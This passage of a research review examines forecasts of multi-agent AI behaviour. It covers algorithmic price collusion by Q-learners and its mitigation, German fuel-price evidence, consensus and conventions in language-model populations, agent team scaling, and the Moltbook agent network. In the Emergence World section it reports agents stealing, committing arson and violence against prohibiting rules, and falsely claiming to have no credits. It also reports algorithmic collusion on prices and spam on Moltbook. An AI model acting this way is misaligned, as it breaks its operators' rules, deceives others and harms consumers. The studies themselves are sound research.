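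Several studies support the critics. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which short-sighted sellers charged competitive prices once they also used economic theory to update their estimates of what the prices they hadn't chosen would have earned. In another study, algorithms that had no way to punish still reached high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that Q-learners with enough random exploration don't collude. For such reasons, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion.

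Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also examined the supposed punishment. They first repeated the forced price cut and got the same pattern as Calvano and colleagues. Then they forced a seller to *raise* its price, which can only help its rival, and the rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle. These pairs would have returned to their old behaviour after any disturbance, so the return isn't evidence of a deliberate response to cheating. Even pairs with random Q-values returned in 70% of trials, although they took 14 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

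Next, the sellers faced a partner that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. A seller that accounted for this punishment should not have undercut the partner, but 77% of the sellers did so within four rounds.

Finally, they calculated the best response to each seller's fixed strategy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that planned a series of prices, taking the rival's reactions into account, could have increased its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original study, the possible gain was 10.4%.

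This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who report that both sellers were playing a best response in about half of the runs and that there was very little scope for exploiting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation covered only one-step changes from the prices the sellers normally charged. If so, both results can be correct.

Calvano and colleagues give another argument that the sellers punish price cuts. After one seller was forced to cut its price slightly, both went on to charge even less than that forced price. The researchers argue that this would be hard to explain if the sellers were just returning to the prices they had settled on. However, a Q-learner stores a separate estimate for each combination of prices, so its prices don't have to return smoothly. The researchers' results for sellers without memory are stronger evidence that reactions to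 past prices matter.

The most likely explanation combines both views. The sellers' reactions make a simple price cut unprofitable, but they don't protect the high price against a better plan. The high price survives because neither seller finds such a plan. The forecast is therefore fragile, because a rival with a better learning algorithm might find one and start competing.

### Training sellers not to collude

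Attempts to prevent high prices provide another test of these explanations. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB, which penalises a seller for treating its rival differently after a price cut. Let $\pi(a \mid D)$ be the probability that the seller chooses price $a$ after a cut by the rival, and $\pi(a \mid C)$ the probability otherwise. The method subtracts

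$$\lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid D) - \pi(a \mid C)\big|$$

from the seller's reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose a seller with two prices chooses the high one 90% of the time normally and 20% of the time after a cut. The sum, including the factor of one half, is 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the seller loses 0.14 per round, a large amount when monopoly profit is only 0.34.

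CURB also trains sellers on invented experiences in which a seller undercuts its rival and the rival does nothing. With both the penalty and the invented experiences, the index fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced it only partly, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it. If the threat of punishment had been the only thing keeping prices high, the penalty alone should have been enough. The invented experiences probably helped by making the sellers re-evaluate price cuts they had stopped trying.

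The method also worked with three sellers, though it needed a stronger penalty, and it greatly reduced the index for sellers based on neural networks. The mathematical guarantee covers only two sellers, and only high prices that depend on punishment. In practice, the method is difficult to apply because the sellers themselves have to use the modified learning rule, which lowers their profits. Generating the invented experiences also requires a formula for the profit from each combination of prices, which a real firm may not have.

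An online marketplace could act without the sellers' cooperation. Sivachandran and Paleja tested two earlier proposals in which the platform favours sellers with lower prices when choosing which ones to show customers. They trained sellers under each rule and then tested them in the ordinary market, where the index was 0.07 for sellers trained under one rule and 0.04 for those trained under the other.

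### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so researchers have detailed data from before and after pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to estimate how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they had to infer which ones did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an earlier summary by two members of the team, describes the method. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four features of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it reacted to the weather. They counted a station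 as an adopter if the largest changes in at least two of these features happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might have bought the software in expectation of growing local demand, and its margins might have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted as an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should have no other effect on its margins. They reasoned that head offices sometimes help their stations pay for new technology, for reasons unrelated to conditions at any single station.

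With this method, they found that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. The most informative results come from markets with only two stations. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that average margins in these markets didn't change if one station adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% in markets with two or three stations when every station adopted it.

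The pattern fits reduced competition better than improved demand prediction, which we would expect to benefit a single adopter and a local monopoly too. It doesn't prove collusion, however. Grondin and colleagues point out that stations may have introduced better pricing models at the same time, and field studies can't separate their effects from those of collusive strategies.

The greatest weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from prices. Misclassifying stations at random would probably have made the estimated effect too small. But a brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 could have altered both its price patterns and its margins without any new software. The instrument would not correct for this, because it is also based on the brand's stations.

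Inferring adoption also complicates the evidence for punishment. In markets where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut. Faster reactions to competitors were one of the signs used to identify adopters, so the method alone would produce some increase in these responses. But the method doesn't explain why responses to price increases stayed the same, which makes the difference between responses to cuts and to increases more informative.

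Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations used, or whether competitors bought the same product. A shared supplier could coordinate prices without any of the learning seen in the simulations. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage, alleging that its product had helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

### Comparing the forecast with the field

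The German stations began to change their pricing in 2017, three years before Calvano and colleagues published their article, so the simulations were not strictly a forecast. But nobody adjusted the simulated market to fit petrol prices, so the rise in margins in both markets is useful evidence. The results from both also suggest that the effect depends on how the sellers' algorithms interact.

The size of the effect is harder to compare. In the simulated market, the competitive margin is 0.47, and it rises to about 0.78 when sellers have trained together, an increase of roughly 64%. When sellers meet new rivals and no longer learn, the price index of 0.13 implies an increase of about 13%. The German estimates of 28% and almost 40% lie between these figures, but a range that wide would not have been much use to a regulator. The range would also change if the simulation used a different formula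 for customer demand.

The simulated sellers also learned far too slowly. With moderate settings, they needed 850,000 rounds on average before their strategies stopped changing. German stations changed their prices about once an hour, according to Frick (2026) in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take almost a century, whereas margins in Germany rose over a couple of years. The simulated sellers began to raise prices long before they finished learning, but the gap is still very large. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) calls it impractical for Q-learners to learn in a live market, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing.

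Frick tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It can choose any price within a range, and it uses neural networks, so one experience also changes its estimates for similar prices. The sellers reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years at one round per hour. But the average index over 100 runs was only about 0.3, lower than if the sellers had chosen prices at random. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests, although in the rest the gain was usually tiny.

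With PPO, the index exceeded 0.8 after about 5,000 rounds, or seven months. These sellers charged high prices all the time and didn't punish price cuts. The choice of algorithm therefore affects the speed, size and mechanism of the price increase, and the algorithm used in the German case is unknown. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, had warned that simple simulated markets allow researchers to use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems that learning systems face in practice.

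Sellers based on large language models may not need a long training period, because they start with a lot of information about prices and competition. Sivachandran and Paleja cite two 2024 studies, one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and the other by Lin and colleagues, as evidence that such agents can also collude. The study by Lin and colleagues concerns companies that divide up the markets for several products. The simulations in which each seller sets a single price could not have predicted this behaviour. Results for Q-learners reveal little about how quickly language-model sellers would reach high prices, or what would make them stop.

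The mechanism in real markets is also uncertain. The German stations reacted more to price cuts but not to price increases, while the simulated sellers in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso responded to both by charging less. The stations' behaviour looks more like ordinary price matching, so even if the software did raise margins, it may have done so through a different mechanism from the one in the simulation.

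This matters for a proposal by Calvano and colleagues that competition authorities could demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry. Testing it only against a copy of itself or the algorithm it trained with might produce high prices that would disappear with other rivals. If authorities instead turned off its learning and tested it against unfamiliar algorithms, they might miss high prices that it would learn to charge after a few months in the same market. A more reliable test would use the competitors' actual algorithms and let every algorithm keep learning for as long as it would in practice.

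## Populations of language-model agents

Agents based on large language models can react sensibly to each other from the first day, because they bring knowledge from their earlier training. In MARL, agents adapt to each other by changing the parameters of their neural networks. In most studies of language-model populations, these parameters (the model's *weights*) stay fixed, and the agents adapt only through the text they read and remember. If $c^i_t$ is the text in front of agent $i$ at time $t$, such as instructions, messages and notes on past events, its next action is a random draw

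$$a^i_t \sim f(\,\cdot \mid c^i_t)$$

from a distribution $f$ that never changes. The other agents' actions become part of $c^i_t$, so each agent still faces a changing problem. But the forecaster has a new advantage. Before any agents meet, they can show a single agent any text they like, record what it does, and repeat this thousands of times. Fukushima's forecasts of group discussions relied on such queries.

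### Agreement in groups of up to 1,000

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied a simple group decision. Each agent supports one of two options with meaningless names, "k" and "z", and the group starts evenly split. At every step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asks it to choose an option. The agents have no memory of earlier steps, receive no reward, and are not told to agree.

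Let $m$ be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nine of the ten models in the study, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1] = \frac{e^{\beta m}}{e^{\beta m} + e^{-\beta m}}$$

The second form is the choice formula from experience-weighted attraction learning, with $m$ and $-m$ as the scores of the two options. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest. De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the *majority force*. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, as it sometimes went against small majorities.

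Suppose 60% of the agents support the first option, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 2$, the next agent chooses it with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The tipping point is $\beta = 1$. Above it, the group moves towards a lasting majority, which for $\beta = 2$ is about 98%. The last few agents then have to join by chance, which happens quickly only if

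$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

In 20 simulations with 50 agents each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but didn't reach it in the roughly ten updates allowed per agent.

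Small groups were a poor guide to large ones, because $\beta$ fell as groups grew for most models. De Marzo and colleagues estimated each model's size limit as the point where its falling $\beta$ meets the rising threshold. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, the time to full agreement increased slowly in small groups but rose sharply near the limit, so a forecast extrapolated from small groups would have been badly wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's times followed the slow increase that the magnet equations predict, although the researchers ran the group of 1,000 only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

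A group above its limit may still agree almost completely. At 30 agents the threshold is 1.7, where the formula gives a lasting majority of about 96%. The limit therefore applies only to unanimity, and an operator worried about agents copying each other cannot assume that large groups are safe.

The formula also depends on the options having meaningless names. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted, even though the program kept swapping the labels at random. The wording of claims had a similar effect on Fukushima's groups. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo's caution that the results do not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks". *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) extends the magnet models to debates in which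 agents may choose among more than two positions.

### Why larger groups stop agreeing

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models by showing single agents lists of different lengths. The majority force fell as the list got longer for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. It did not fall for DeepSeek's chat model or for two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and Itkin concludes that these three have no size limit.

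This conclusion uses the weaker condition, $\beta > 1$, which guarantees a lasting majority but not unanimity. DeepSeek's $\beta$ was about 1.9. Under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter condition, groups of more than about 45 DeepSeek agents would no longer reach full agreement quickly, though about 97% of agents would still choose the same option at any group size. The difference in definitions may also help explain why Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 instead of 80. Itkin also warns that querying single agents overestimates $\beta$ for small groups.

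When Itkin added the number of supporters of each option to GPT-4o's prompt, $\beta$ stopped falling. Itkin infers that the limit comes from the difficulty of reading a long list. However, when asked only which option was more common, GPT-4o did as well with long lists as with short ones, and De Marzo and colleagues also found no major loss of accuracy in counting. It seems more likely that the model can identify the majority but makes less use of it when choosing for itself. Either way, one extra sentence in the prompt removed the limit, so a forecast for a model may not hold after a small change to what its agents see.

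### Replacing agents with formulas

Itkin's larger aim is to forecast whole societies with little computation. The method asks a language model to make a few hundred to a few thousand decisions, fits a simple formula to the answers, and then simulates any number of agents that follow the formula. It works best when all the agents react to the same number, such as the inflation rate. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, as in the mean-field approximation.

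It works less well if each agent sees its own inaccurate version of that number. Suppose agents respond to a signal by squaring it, and three of them see 1, 2 and 3. Their responses are 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67, but the response to the average signal is 4. Adding more agents won't close this gap. Itkin calculated from the fitted formulas for a simulated economy that the error would stop falling at about 29 agents for decisions about work and about 25,000 for decisions about spending. Consistent with this, in simulations with between 100 and 3,200 agents, the error for work stayed flat while the error for spending kept falling.

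A lasting error also appears when agents see only what their own community sees, unless the forecaster models each community separately. Itkin checked these predictions on 13 sets of answers from models by five companies, and the three main predictions held for 12 of the sets. This is encouraging, but Itkin stored each prediction together with its result, so the records can't prove that the prediction came first. Itkin also didn't run the models used in the original simulations, so it remains untested whether the method would reproduce their published numbers.

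The same study illustrates why a forecast needs a baseline. EconAgent, a simulated economy with language-model households, is known for reproducing Okun's law, a link between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that the simulation also reproduces the law with households whose decisions ignore economic conditions, because the law follows from the simulation's accounting. But EconAgent's link between unemployment and inflation did depend on how the households behaved.

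### Conventions and biases that first choices don't reveal

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each interaction pairs two agents chosen at random from a group of 24, and each agent picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents see their last five interactions in their prompts but aren't told that they belong to a larger group.

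Groups based on each of four models settled on a single letter, and for three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, so in this case the results from small groups predicted the outcome in larger ones. One probable reason is that each agent reads roughly five interactions however large the group is, whereas the lists used by De Marzo and colleagues get longer with every added agent.

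Every model's groups adopted certain letters as the convention more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. It chose M 48.7% of the time in its second interaction and 56.3% in its third.

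The bias came from how the model responded to mixed experience. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M next with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped in that history, an unbiased agent would choose Q with probability 0.85, but the model chose it with probability 0.45. As M became more common, agents succeeded with it more often and kept using it.

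Testing only an agent's first choice would therefore miss the bias, but a more thorough test of single agents would catch it. After two interactions, only eight histories are likely, and a forecaster can query the model on each. The number of possible histories grows quickly with longer memories and more letters, which makes this kind of test harder.

The strength of a convention was also hard to predict. Ashery and colleagues started groups with full agreement on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. The shares are not fully comparable, because the Llama 3 70B agents had shorter memories and played in groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent. Still, the range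 is so wide that the threshold of about 25% suggested by earlier experiments with people would be a poor forecast for language models.

### Predicting which team will do best

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tries to use properties of the model, the task and the team to predict how best to organise several agents working on one task. Its newest version compares a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents work independently, report to a coordinating agent, debate with each other, or combine coordination and debate. Testing these five arrangements with eight or nine models on each of six sets of tasks gives 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same total budget for reasoning.

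Teams helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because its members could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On planning tasks from Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, a team of independent agents lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. The average change across all tasks and types of team was close to zero.

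The researchers fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict success rates. On configurations left out of the fit, it explained 37% of the variation, or 41% when ability was measured by how well each model does alone on the same six sets of tasks. But a formula with four parameters, based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, already explained 36%, so the extra measurements of teamwork, such as message frequency and duplicated effort, added almost nothing. One reason may be that the researchers used the same values for a given type of team on every task, so the measurements couldn't help predict where that type would work unusually well or badly.

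The formula was better at ranking teams than at predicting their success rates. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a prediction from the model's ability alone. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google blog post about the earlier version with 180 configurations, describes this as success on 87% of "unseen tasks". But according to the newest version, the held-out configurations came from sets of tasks also used to fit the formula, and when the researchers held out a whole set, success rates were difficult to predict. A stricter test of the ranking would compare the formula's choices with always choosing the arrangement that is usually best for each set of tasks.

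Chance also affects which arrangement scores best. Two of the six task sets used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their success rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points. On one of these, a set of software repairs, the average success rates of the five arrangements differed by only 8 points.

Adding two sets of tasks also weakened an earlier finding. On the original four, coordination overhead seemed to hurt performance significantly more when agents had many tools. On all six, the estimated effect was a fifth as large and no longer statistically significant.

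The researchers are most confident that teams help little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their strongest statistical evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Their claim depends on extra agents helping less on tasks where a single agent does well, and that effect does not clearly survive the strictest check. The result that does survive is that those tasks are also easier for teams. The two added task sets give better support, since the 45% rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

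Team size alone is a poor predictor of how much computation a team uses. Three agents took 11 reasoning turns on average when they worked independently and 26 when they debated. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a debating team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, which doesn't establish that eight agents produce the best software.

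### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied agents that live together without a shared task. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulator and which Angelo (2026) describes in *Fortune* as an enterprise AI startup. The company has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary tests of AI models are insufficient and that its platform can fill the gap.

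Each of five simulated towns had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, including tools for voting, stealing, punching and arson. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. According to Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents had to earn energy by acting, and died if they ran out or if the others voted to remove them. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The towns were otherwise identical at the start.

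| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rapid increase until all the agents had died | Few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Steady increase throughout | Moderate, with some opposition |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None |
| Mixed | 3 | Rapid increase, then levelled off | Most votes, with heavy opposition |

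Akkil and colleagues ran each condition "several times" but don't give the number, and the results above come from one representative run per town. They report that the broad outcome was the same in every run of a condition, while the exact numbers varied. If so, earlier runs could have predicted the type of society quite well, but details would have been much harder to predict. In the mixed town, for instance, the survivors voted to create a new agent and published a welcome letter for it, but the agent never appeared.

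The study's most important claim is that agents behaved differently in mixed company. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were crimes:

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Only Grok's crime rate changed much. Akkil and colleagues suggest that its agents adapted to more peaceful neighbours. This is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The Grok-only town also collapsed within four days, so its crime rate covers only a short period of crisis. Claude's increase consists of three crimes, all committed by one of two agents that together took more than 8,000 actions.

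Agents running the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 crimes, and the third committed three. One or two unusual agents could therefore easily account for a change in a model's average. The deaths of seven agents could also help explain why crime in the mixed town levelled off, even if the survivors' attitudes did not change.

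The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed cases of deception, in which agents asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed they had some. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such cases there and 4 in the Grok town. But ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, while the Grok agents had at most 40 agent-days in total. The rates are therefore similar, at 0.12 and at least 0.10 cases per agent-day. A forecast based only on crime counts would still have been misleading about how honest the Claude agents would be.

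Akkil and colleagues also argue that early measurements could predict the long-run outcome, because the towns had clearly diverged within the first week. The Grok town had already died out by then, so a useful warning would have had to come much earlier. Akkil and colleagues did not test a warning rule on new runs. The results may differ for stronger models, since the study used each company's cheaper models.

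### Agents on a real social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents can post, comment and vote in topical communities, while humans are only supposed to watch. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also work as personal assistants and coding tools, so they are closer to everyday use than agents created for an experiment.

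In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. These norms resemble the conventions in the letter game, which suggests that conformity isn't just a product of simple simulations. However, agents in one community may write alike because they use the same model, or because owners with similar interests sent them there. Random pairing rules out the second explanation in the letter game, but observation alone can't rule it out on Moltbook.

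*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes more sceptically that the interaction may be only a thin imitation of human behaviour, without sustained exchange, or a form of social behaviour very different from ours. Both studies can be right, since an agent can copy a community's style without holding a real conversation. A simulation that correctly predicted shared norms could therefore still be wrong about how the agents interact.

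Moltbook also differs from the simulations in what agents see. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, every agent saw every choice. On Moltbook, attention is extremely uneven, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. If most agents read the same popular posts, Itkin's argument implies that a simple model of the average agent might work quite well, but such a model would probably fail if agents mostly read their own communities. A forecaster would need to know how the site chooses which posts to show as well as how agents respond to them.

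The simplest simulations, such as those in which agents choose between two letters, also leave out owners who might want to use the agents for advertising or fraud. They therefore could not have predicted the spam and other malicious activity found on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 types of malicious activity there and examined two spam campaigns. It also cites an earlier study that found explosive growth followed by spam and falling engagement.

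Agents may not have written all the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction, but *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls it a network "Any Human Can Control". To compare simulations with Moltbook, researchers would first have to identify accounts that run on their own. They could then query copies of those agents privately, publish a forecast of how the agents' behaviour would change in a community, and check it against what the agents post.
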